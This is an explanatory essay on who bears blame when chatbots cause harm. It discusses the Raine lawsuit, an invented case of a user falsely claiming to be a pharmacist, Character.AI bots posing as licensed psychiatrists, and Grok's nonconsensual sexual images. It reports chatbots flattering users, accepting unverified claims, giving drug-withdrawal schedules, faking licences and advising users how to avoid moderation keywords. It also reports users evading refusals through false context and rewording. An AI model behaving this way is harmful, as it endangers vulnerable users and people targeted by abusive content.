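# Who is to blame when a chatbot does harm: developers, platforms, users and models

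## Who is involved when a chatbot does harm, and what "responsible" means

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to continue whatever text it receives. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. More than 900 million people were using it each week by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). People use chatbots for help with homework and computer code, and also talk to them about illness, loneliness and sometimes despair. Some of those conversations have ended badly, and families have gone to court over them.

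Blame is hard to assign partly because no person writes a chatbot's reply. Four parties contribute to it. The developer trains the model and sets its general behaviour. The platform offers the chatbot to the public and hosts the conversation. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT, but many apps rent a model from a developer and add their own character. The user writes the messages and may steer the replies, which means shaping them through instructions, role-play, false context, persistence or attempts to get round safeguards. (A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful replies or limit their effect, such as a refusal, a crisis message or an age check.) The model generates the words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers think that current computer systems cannot bear moral responsibility. The model's behaviour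 is still part of the explanation of what went wrong.

### How a reply comes about

The developer trains the model long before users talk to it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a list of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The developer first adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well across a huge collection of books, websites and other writing. In a second round of training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare sample replies, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. This second round is largely why models refuse dangerous requests. It also causes much of their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests, because raters often prefer replies that agree with them. The developer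 picks the data, writes the raters' guidelines, decides what to test and chooses the release date. Users have almost no influence at this stage, except that some developers train later models on users' chats and ratings.

Conversations do not change a model's parameters after release. From then on, people influence its replies mainly by changing the text it receives. The platform writes the start of that text, called the system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally never sees. These instructions can give the chatbot a name and a temperament, rule out topics, or specify a response to any mention of self-harm. The same model can behave like a curt office assistant under one system prompt and like a devoted friend under another. A developer that rents out its model gives up some control over this behavior, although it can train the model to disregard certain instructions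 and can forbid some uses in its contract with the platform.

Many platforms also store notes from the user's earlier conversations. Software copies these notes into the model's input so that the chatbot appears to remember. The platform decides whether to have this memory feature and what it saves. The user supplies the content, and can often delete it or switch the feature off. In a memorandum filed in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which joins lawsuits against OpenAI, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's persistent memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and, along with sycophancy and humanlike mannerisms, fostered a harmful psychological dependency.

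The conversation so far comes next in the text. The model retains nothing between messages, so the platform's software resends the earlier exchange each time, including the model's replies. This is how user steering builds up. If a user claims to be a nurse in the third message, the claim is still there at the fiftieth, along with every reply that accepted it. The replies also influence the user, who reads them before writing the next message. The platform can interrupt the build-up, for instance by ending a conversation after a certain length or inserting a reminder of the safety rules partway through.

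The user's latest message goes at the end of the text given to the model. The model generates a reply from all of this text, one piece at a time and usually with some randomness, so a user who is refused may get an answer by sending the same message again. The platform has another chance to intervene here, because separate software can check the message before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. That software can block the reply, replace it with a crisis message or alert a human reviewer. The user reads whatever gets through and decides whether to act on it, and the reply becomes part of the text the model uses for its next reply.

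### Four meanings of "responsible"

"The company is responsible" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about a chatbot case often have different ones in mind.

The least demanding sense of responsibility is causal: having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. By that standard, all four parties are responsible for nearly every reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the manufacturer had tested it too little and exaggerated its reliability, the interface was poor, and the follow-up of accident reports was inadequate. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person,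 since one failing might not have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Tracing causes identifies many candidates for blame but does not rank them.

Not every party involved in a harm is morally responsible for it. A party is morally responsible for an outcome when it is appropriate to blame or praise that party for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses share three requirements: the person had some causal influence over what happened, knew or could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. The first and third requirements together can be called the control condition, and the second the knowledge condition.

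A person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver who causes a serious accident. The driver may be too incapacitated at the wheel to meet the conditions for blame, but the accident traces back to the earlier decision to drink. The example is relevant to developers, who make all their main decisions before the conversation in which someone comes to harm. Control also comes in degrees. People generally consider adults more autonomous than children, and they see addiction and mental illness as limits on autonomy. This makes users harder to judge, because someone who steers a chatbot towards a dangerous reply may be fifteen or seriously ill.

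The usual test of knowledge is what someone could reasonably have foreseen, and that changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a piece of code that copies itself, which multiplied much faster than expected. Such programs were then relatively new, so it was unclear whether the programmer had been negligent, but nobody today would accept the excuse that the spread was unforeseeable. Bad design can also make users less aware of what a system is doing. One Therac-25 operator had seen so many cryptic error messages, most of them irrelevant to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient.

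In a chatbot conversation, control and knowledge tend to be split between different parties. The developer has the most control over how the model generally behaves but usually knows nothing about the particular user. The user knows why the question matters and whether the story behind it is true, but cannot see the model's hidden instructions and may not realize how readily it agrees with people. The platform often stores the whole conversation, but its staff may not have read it. Much of the disagreement about blame is over how much control and knowledge a party must have to be responsible, and whether a party that could easily have found something out counts as having known it.

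Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair harm, as distinct from blame for past harm. The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn argues that programmers have neglected it. In one of his examples, a programmer had to write software that raised and lowered an X-ray device on a pole. The programmer solved the problem as given but never considered that a patient might be underneath. When a technician later lowered the device to tabletop height, it crushed a patient who was still there. In Gotterbarn's view, programmers have a duty to consider such possibilities even if the law doesn't require it and nobody is held to account afterwards. A party that has done nothing wrong can still have this kind of responsibility because it is well placed to prevent the next accident.

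Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or submit to a penalty, and it may exist without moral fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum contrasts it with accountability, which requires everyone connected to an outcome to answer for their part in it. The search for a liable party can stop once there is somebody to pay, and the others involved then don't have to answer for their part. A court may therefore decide who owes money without deciding who is morally responsible.

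### The death of Adam Raine

*Raine v. OpenAI* brought these questions to wide attention. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, including some in which he wrote about suicidal thoughts. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025.

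Most of the rest is allegation. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025), a statement from lawyers on the family's side, ChatGPT gradually became part of Adam's life over several months, validated and encouraged his thoughts of suicide, and helped him plan. The parents' complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT went from helping with schoolwork to being something closer to a "confidant and therapist". The parents also allege that OpenAI, which already blocked requests for copyrighted material, could have stopped the conversations or passed messages to human reviewers but chose not to. According to the complaint, as reported in Arshad (2025), *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of the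 messages. If that figure is accurate, it bears directly on the knowledge condition, though a software flag does not establish that any employee saw it.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. As Carrier Management reported, the company's lawyers wrote that Adam had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. OpenAI also argues that he misused the product and worked around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to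 keep only part of them sealed. Both sides draw on the same chats, and OpenAI's count of referrals and the complaint's quoted replies can both be accurate without showing what the conversations were like as a whole.

The legal claims show that a company can be liable without being to blame. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. Negligence requires proof that the company was careless, but strict liability for a defective design does not, so the parents could in principle win on that claim without showing that anyone at OpenAI behaved badly. OpenAI also took on forward-looking responsibility without accepting blame when, after the suit, it announced new parental controls and alerts for teenagers in distress while continuing to deny that its product had caused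 the death.

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine suit with eleven others, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. His order was procedural and did not decide who was at fault. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

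### An invented case: the man who said he was a pharmacist

The Raine case is hard to use for testing theories of blame because one company is both developer and platform, and the parties dispute much of what happened. An invented case with fixed facts is easier to work with.

Developer D trains a model. Platform P, a separate company, uses it to build a companion app with a chatbot meant to act as a friend. A man who uses the app wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine. He asks the chatbot how, and it refuses to advise him. He then falsely claims to be a pharmacist preparing a leaflet, and the chatbot gives him a schedule for stopping. He follows it. The chatbot praises his resolve for three weeks, and he ends up in hospital.

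In a lawsuit from late October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for coming off the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). They claim this contributed to her death, but no court had tested that claim, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

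In the invented case, every party affected the result at different steps. D's training produced both the model's refusal and its readiness to accept an unverified claim about the man's profession. P wrote the hidden instructions and hosted the conversation for three weeks. The man supplied the false context and acted on the reply. The model generated the schedule and then the praise. By the time it praised him, the conversation was plainly about a man stopping his own medicine, despite what he had written earlier about a leaflet.

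Several facts are unknown. D may or may not have tested how its model responds to people who falsely claim a profession. The chatbot's warmth may have come from D's training or from an instruction by P to always be encouraging. P's software may have flagged the conversation, or P may have had no such software. The man may have understood the danger quite well, or his illness may have clouded his judgement. Anyone who assigns blame here has to say which of these facts would change the verdict.

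## The case for holding the company responsible

The case for blaming a chatbot company is that it could foresee the kind of harm its chatbot did and had the means to make it less likely, even though nobody at the company chose the chatbot's words or knew them in advance. Voinea, Register and colleagues argue this in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), published in the philosophy journal *Topoi*. The title alludes to Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, after which observers reported more suicides among young men. The paper compares what a chatbot company owes its users with what a novelist owes readers.

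### Novels, video games and chatbots

The comparison starts from the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Children at play may agree that a cup is a stethoscope, and the cup then guides what they imagine. Walton calls such an object a prop and thinks that the text of a novel works in the same way. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) extends the idea to the text that a chatbot generates, and Voinea and colleagues build on that account. The account explains how users can become attached to a chatbot without believing that it is a person. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. "I don't actually believe he's real," she said, but she added that his effects on her life were real. Ayrin and ChatGPT created the fiction together, since she chose Leo's personality and the chatbot made up further details, including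 two other lovers.

Voinea and colleagues compare novels, games and chatbots by how much the creator controls, how far the fictional world changes, how active the audience is, and whether the experience has natural breaks. A novelist controls every word before publication and almost nothing afterwards. All readers get the same text, which they can interpret but not change, and they can stop and think at the end of a chapter or the book. Game developers write the rules and much of the story, and can release updates later. Players make choices within those rules and sometimes find ways round them, and most games have breaks at the end of a level or mission. A chatbot company sets a starting personality and some forbidden topics, but most of the content comes from the conversation. The fiction changes with each message and can include events from the user's own life. It has no obvious end, because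 the chatbot is available at any hour through an app that looks like the ones people use to text their friends.

Voinea and colleagues deny that chatbot companies are less responsible than novelists merely because they determine less of what their audience reads. They adopt a deliberately minimal account of moral responsibility, in which everyone has a duty to avoid acts and omissions that a reasonably prudent person could foresee contributing to harm. Someone who could have foreseen a harm and taken steps to reduce the risk, but did not, can be blamed even without intending harm or predicting the exact event.

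By this standard, Goethe bore little responsibility. He could not know how each reader would take the book, and he could not change the copies already sold. Game developers bear more, because they can study players' behaviour in bulk and respond to it, as Riot Games did when it built systems to detect abusive behaviour in *League of Legends*. Chatbot companies have less control over the words than Goethe did, but much more over what happens after release. They can go further than game developers by examining individual conversations as they happen, and they can change the product at any time. When the company behind Replika, a companion app, noticed that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, it reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play.

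The design of companion chatbots strengthens the case against the company. Their stored memories, constant flattery and messages such as "I missed you so much when you didn't write yesterday" play on the habits of human friendship. Voinea and colleagues call the result "leaky" fiction because users find it harder to separate from real life. They presume that companies choose such features to keep people coming back. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) uses companion users' accounts to make a similar complaint, that platforms profit from emotional engagement and push responsibility for the resulting harm back onto the people who suffer it.

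The *Topoi* paper concludes that a company can be responsible for certain harms if it fails to take reasonable steps against risks it can manage. This is narrower and easier to defend than the abstract's claim that companies "are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm", under which even a company that had taken every reasonable care would be to blame. If grave harms kept recurring despite reasonable steps, the most responsible option might be to withdraw the chatbot.

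### Partial control

A company that controls only part of what its chatbot writes can still be to blame for making a category of harmful reply too likely, even if it didn't choose any particular reply. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The die's manufacturer sets the odds without choosing how any roll lands, and a developer likewise sets the odds of different replies through its training data and methods. The control that matters for blame is the ability to make harmful replies rarer at a reasonable cost.

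Even a rare problem can affect many people when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert applies that rate to 900 million weekly users and gets 630,000 people. OpenAI therefore cannot treat such users as unexpected, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of them.

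A company has less control when the user works against it. Hilbert accepts that causal responsibility can shift towards a user whose instructions dominated the reply and who got round reasonable safeguards. Much then depends on which safeguards count as reasonable. A company may have done all that anyone could ask if its safeguard fails only after days of technical effort, but if the safeguard fails whenever a user types one untrue sentence, the company still controls how likely harm is and has left it too likely.

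Hilbert's broader thesis is less helpful for assigning blame. He argues that responsibility follows human intention, and that every reply traces back through deployment and training to someone's choice of what the model should optimise. This is mostly a claim about causes, and it covers so many people, including investors, that blame has to depend on who could have foreseen the harm.

### Monitoring

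Voinea and colleagues also rely on companies' power to monitor conversations, but that power does not by itself create a duty to use it. A telephone company could listen for callers in distress, and most people would be appalled if it did. Users may likewise tell a chatbot things because no other person is there. Monitoring software also makes mistakes, and Voinea and colleagues concede that it struggles with sarcasm, idiom and context. A duty to watch every conversation would therefore intrude on many people who were in no danger.

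But a company should not escape blame by choosing not to look. A better basis for the duty is how easily the company could have found out. For example, Pennsylvania has sued Character Technologies, which runs the role-play site Character.AI. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026). A state investigator searched for "psychiatry", found many characters, and picked "Emilie", described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The chatbot allegedly claimed to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence and gave a false number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026.

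Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, told Law360 that the suit raises the question of how much a developer must police the use of its tool, since a user had made the character. Nobody could check 18 million characters by hand, but if the allegations are right, one search would have turned up characters posing as psychiatrists without anyone reading private chats. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*, reports that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when a reporter prompted them. The reporter went looking for such replies, so the result does not measure how often they occur in ordinary use, but it shows that those companies could easily have tested for them.

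A company's ability to monitor conversations supports a duty to test for known kinds of harm and look for patterns, more than a duty to watch every user. Once the company has found signs of harm, its duty to act is much stronger. If OpenAI's systems did flag hundreds of messages in the Raine case, as the complaint alleges, the dispute is about what the company should have done with warnings it already had.

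### How far the fiction analogy excuses companies

People don't usually blame novelists for what readers do, partly because readers know that a novel is fiction. Chatbot users often know that their conversations are fiction too. Character.AI displays a notice that "everything Characters say is made up". Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt* describes a study according to which users recognise these conversations as make-believe, and so feel no guilt about wiping a chatbot's memory. If that is right, a user who acts on a chatbot's suggestion looks rather like a reader who imitates Goethe's Werther, and the company's position looks like Goethe's.

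Voinea and colleagues reply that the design of companion chatbots makes it harder for users to tell pretence from reality, especially children, teenagers and people with insecure attachment styles. Their own examples are poor evidence for this, because Ayrin and the other users they quote all knew that they were pretending. They also infer the effect of the design from its features and from earlier research, without measuring it. The analogy may therefore excuse companies more than Voinea and colleagues allow when the user is an adult who knows the relationship is pretence. Even then, that knowledge may not protect the user enough. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, conclude that the fiction view offers some insight but does not resolve the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency, exploitation and delusion.

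The novelist's excuse is weakest when the user wants facts. Mallory argues that people can learn about the world from chatbots even though the text is, strictly speaking, part of a game of make-believe. Someone who asks how to stop taking a medicine is asking in earnest and will probably treat the answer as information, so the company cannot claim that excuse for it. Critics can make the case against the company on foreseeability and control alone, without the analogy to a novelist.

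### When the developer and the platform are different firms

Voinea and colleagues treat each AI company as a single actor. When a companion app rents its model from another firm, control is split roughly as follows:

| | Who usually controls it | What the other firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The platform can test the model and choose a different one |
| Persona | Platform, sometimes with a user who writes the character | The developer can train the model to refuse certain roles |
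| Memory | Platform | The developer can test how the model behaves with long histories |
| Age checks | Platform | The developer can require them by contract |
| Conversation logs | Platform | The developer may see messages if it runs the model on its own servers, but often knows little about the user |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that liability should fall on whoever controls the part that failed. Under this rule, a contract naming the platform as the chatbot's owner would not make the platform liable for parts it doesn't control. The rule works well for a failure in one place, such as a missing age check, but is harder to apply when a weakness in the model does damage only in a particular setting. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers generally have more technical expertise, while the firms that build on their models know more about the context of use. It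 also argues that developers can handle some risks more reliably in the model itself than every downstream firm can separately. A model's tendency to accept any claim about the user's profession looks like one of these risks, since every platform that rents the model inherits it.

When a developer and a platform divide control of a chatbot, each has an excuse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which the downstream firm blames the model and the upstream firm blames how its customer used it. A model update may even change the platform's product without the platform knowing. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites earlier work on the "accountability horizon", meaning that firms can see little of the supply chain beyond their own contractual partners. But a developer and a platform that deal directly with each other are contractual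 partners. They can agree that the developer will pass on known failures and the platform will report incidents, so a firm that never asked for such terms has a poor excuse for not knowing about those problems.

Each firm's share of responsibility also depends on its conduct. Hilbert thinks that a platform that removes a model's safeguards should bear more of the liability and the developer less. A supplier can bear more responsibility if it knew the risks. Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, had talked with a Character.AI chatbot. Google did not run the app, but it remained a defendant in the suit that followed his death because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while aware of the risks.

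*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) notes that users who write characters on sites like Character.AI add another layer of authorship. Athni (2026) reports in *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* that Pennsylvania nevertheless sued only the company. The argument from control supports that choice, because Character Technologies could retrain the model and take down similar characters made by other users, while whoever wrote the character Emilie's description could do neither.

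### Chatbots that do a professional's work

Pennsylvania's suit treats the chatbot's conduct as unlicensed medical practice by the company. MacCarthy (2025) generalises this idea in *AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots*, arguing that a provider should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human adviser liable. A doctor who uses a chatbot as a tool remains responsible for the treatment, but when a patient consults the chatbot directly, no professional is involved and the company is in effect practising medicine without a licence. MacCarthy suggests that the company should also be liable for advice that would be malpractice if it came from a doctor.

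Athni does not think that disclaimers free companies from responsibility. He compares them to a carmaker's announcement that its brakes sometimes fail and that drivers should not rely on them, which nobody would accept as a substitute for working brakes. Chatbots answer medical questions in fluent language, so companies can expect people to ask such questions and act on the replies. Some companies also profit from the appearance of expertise. He gives the example of Doctronic, a prescription-renewal service that partnered with the state of Utah in January 2026. It markets itself as an AI doctor but states in its disclaimers that it is unlicensed and does not practise medicine.

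Plaintiffs have begun to use the licensing argument against general-purpose chatbots. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals. The parents in the epilepsy case also allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising without a licence, Law360 reports. Seven US states have banned AI chatbots for therapy, according to Ruder (2026) in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*.

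The main difficulty is deciding when a conversation becomes the practice of medicine. *The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, by Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen for the Petrie-Flom Center, raises this problem. With a human doctor, an appointment or a fee helps to mark the boundary, but people use a chatbot for both homework and distress in the same window, under the same subscription. In mental health, conversation is itself part of the treatment, so a chatbot can move from sympathy to therapy without any clear boundary between them. Pennsylvania largely avoided the problem by choosing a case in which the chatbot character claimed to have a licence. Giving someone a personal schedule for coming off a prescribed drug is also fairly clearly the practice of medicine, whatever the chatbot calls itself.

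MacCarthy holds that companies must either make such answers safe or stop their chatbots from giving them. Under this strict professional standard, many companies would probably have their chatbots refuse, and people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose an often useful source of information.

The comparison with human professionals can also help the company when a user lies. A pharmacist who answers a question from an impostor posing convincingly as a colleague is not usually to blame. The test is whether a careful professional would have believed the story, and how long they would have kept believing it.

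### The verdict on the medicine case

On this view, developer D and platform P share the blame for what happened to the man who said he was a pharmacist, and P probably deserves more of it.

D could foresee that some people would falsely claim a profession after the model refused them. If D never tested for this, it neglected an easy precaution. If it found the weakness and warned P, much of the blame passes to P. D has a partial defence, because a model that answers pharmacists' questions is useful in a hospital or a pharmacy, and D may not have known enough about P's users. P lacks this defence. It ran a companion app, where few people need professional leaflets about stopping medicines and some are likely to be lonely or ill.

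The man's lie partly excuses the companies for the schedule the chatbot gave him, though a careful pharmacist would have been suspicious because he had just asked about stopping his own medicine. The lie is a much weaker excuse for the three weeks of praise, because no careful professional would have kept believing in the leaflet for that long. The praise is mainly P's fault if P had told the chatbot always to be encouraging, but D shares the blame if the warmth came from D's training. P is more to blame if its staff ignored a flag. Having no flagging software would not clear P, because anyone who offers people an artificial friend can expect some of them to talk about their health.

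## The case for holding the user responsible

The man in the medicine case got his schedule by inventing a profession and a leaflet after the chatbot refused to advise him. The companies can object that they had a safeguard and he chose to defeat it. More generally, someone who knowingly supplies false context, gets round a refusal or asks for abusive content deliberately brings about the result, even though a machine writes the words.

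In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that when someone makes a free, deliberate and informed choice to do harm, we usually trace the harm to that choice and no further back. If an arsonist burns down a house with a neighbour's matches, we blame the arsonist. A user who tricks a chatbot with a false story can look like the arsonist, because the user knows what the reply is for and is often the only person who knows that the story is false. The company has to let its chatbot take most of what people write at face value, or honest nurses and novelists would find it useless.

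The argument works only as far as the user's choice really was free, deliberate and informed, and users differ greatly in this.

### Degrees of steering

A user who asks an ordinary question barely steers the chatbot's answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a wrong answer did nothing to cause the error except ask. That user might be careless to act on a surprising answer about something serious without checking it, but is not really its author.

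Role-play influences the replies much more, usually without deceit. Companion apps sell it, and a user who asks for a gloomy poet and gets gloomy verse is using the product normally. But role-play can also disguise a request that the chatbot has already refused. When a user repeats such a request inside a story, their responsibility depends on whether they wanted the story or the information in it.

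False context is a lie about something that affects whether the chatbot should answer, such as who is asking or why. It adds to the user's responsibility because it hides the danger from the model and from any software that checks the conversation. The motive still matters, because a user can choose to deceive the chatbot without choosing the injury that follows. For example, a patient may claim to be a nurse only because the chatbot gives nurses fuller answers, with no thought of coming to harm.

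The case for blaming the user is strongest when they deliberately try to get around a refusal by rewording the request, sending it again or opening a new account. A refusal is also a warning, so a user who carries on can't easily claim ignorance of the risk. The warning is unclear, though, if the chatbot refuses one wording and accepts another that means the same. People also learn to rephrase because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests.

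This scale measures how hard the user worked to get the reply, not how bad their purpose was. A novelist may put some effort into getting around a refusal for an innocent reason, while someone with a cruel purpose may simply ask.

### Sexual images made with Grok

On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI switched on one-click photo editing in Grok, its chatbot built into the social network X, according to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*. Many users then simply asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children.

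The case for holding the user responsible is strongest when the user wrongs another person. A South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had used it to generate an image of her and had posted the result publicly, according to court filings described in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. Someone else had deliberately requested the image, with no reason to think she had agreed to it. How xAI trained the model does not excuse that person.

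On 14 January, Musk made the case for holding users responsible. He wrote that Grok acts only on users' prompts and refuses illegal requests, and that anyone who used it to make illegal material would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. He attributed any failures to "adversarial hacking" of prompts and said the company would fix such bugs. In July xAI sued a man who had allegedly used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*. According to Deepfake Watch, the complaint alleges that he opened accounts under false identities and kept reworking his prompts after Grok refused them.

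Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November 2026 for allegedly misleading consumers about Grok's safety. X's safety team responded that day, saying that users who had tried to make such images were "deliberately violating our Terms of Service and working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" (Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*, 2026).

That description fits the man xAI sued, if the allegations are true, but it fits many other users badly. The plaintiffs in a class action against xAI say that people typed plain instructions such as "Remove her clothes." In February, after xAI had added restrictions, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented. According to Virginia's complaint, the state's investigators also found that Grok would advise users to avoid the words that triggered its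 moderation. A company can hardly blame users for getting round its safeguards in a way its own chatbot suggested.

Virginia goes further and alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. It argues in its complaint that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (quoted in The Record, *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images*, 2026). Oregon argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

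Musk's comparison with uploading is fair to the user but understates the company's role. A website only hosts the pictures its users upload, whereas Grok made these pictures and, on X, often posted them publicly.

The user who typed a plain request is fully to blame for the image, but this does not by itself reduce the company's blame. The company may also be seriously to blame, because it could have blocked such an obvious request. The woman in the photograph can hold both to account. The user's wrongdoing helps the company's defense only if it shows that reasonable safeguards would have failed anyway. Months of false identities and reworked prompts are some evidence that they would have failed, but a three-word instruction is evidence that they would have worked.

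Holding users responsible also requires the company's help, since it has the records that identify them. xAI reports that so far in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and that at least 244 arrests followed. But an amended complaint of July 2026, described by Deepfake Watch, alleges that in one plaintiff's case xAI sent a single report containing only the original, innocent photograph. The complaint also alleges that xAI then did not answer when investigators asked for the generated images and the data that would have identified the user.

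The class action in which plaintiffs describe those plain instructions began on 23 January 2026 in a federal court in California. The original complaint accuses xAI of knowing the danger to women and girls and choosing to profit from it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). Four people are now suing under pseudonyms. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, but the judge refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable.

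### Why users can deserve blame without deserving credit

A user can deserve blame for harm done with a chatbot even if the chatbot did nearly all the work. In *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues argue that credit for an achievement depends largely on a person's own effort and skill, so a student who has a language model write a good essay deserves less praise than one who writes it alone. Blame does not depend on effort in this way. A person can deserve it for meaning harm or being careless, however easy the harm was to do. A user who types a short prompt may therefore deserve little credit for a good result but a lot of blame for a bad one.

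The asymmetry fits the Grok users well, but it is less useful when a chatbot's reply hurts the person reading it. It applies most naturally to someone who uses generated content, for instance by publishing it, and could have checked it first, unlike a teenager reading a reply alone. The asymmetry also doesn't settle how the user's blame compares with the company's. The company built the model with great skill and takes credit for its helpful answers, so it can't credibly claim that prompts alone explain the harmful ones.

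### OpenAI's misuse defence

When the user who steered the chatbot is also the person harmed, holding the user responsible serves mainly as a defence for the company. OpenAI used this defence in its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. The filing lists possible causes of his death, including his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings, The Decoder reported. They also pointed out that the terms of use forbade asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on its output as their only source of factual information, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

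The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". He accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", Carrier Management reported. The family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter. They argue that long, intimate conversations with an agreeable chatbot were normal use of the product.

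OpenAI's strongest evidence is its count of the times its chatbot referred Adam to help, which it puts at more than 100. If the count is right, Adam repeatedly received something like a warning, which makes it harder to argue that he was uninformed. But the referrals also weaken the claim that he hid his intentions, because each one suggests that the system had detected signs of danger. He may have been open in some messages and disguised his purpose in others. OpenAI would then have to explain why the earlier, open messages did not make its chatbot more cautious about the later ones.

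The claim that his use was unforeseeable is weaker still, because a company that forbids people to ask for advice about self-harm evidently expects some of them to ask. The term about factual information is also irrelevant to much of the complaint, since the parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, and encouragement can do harm without being factually wrong.

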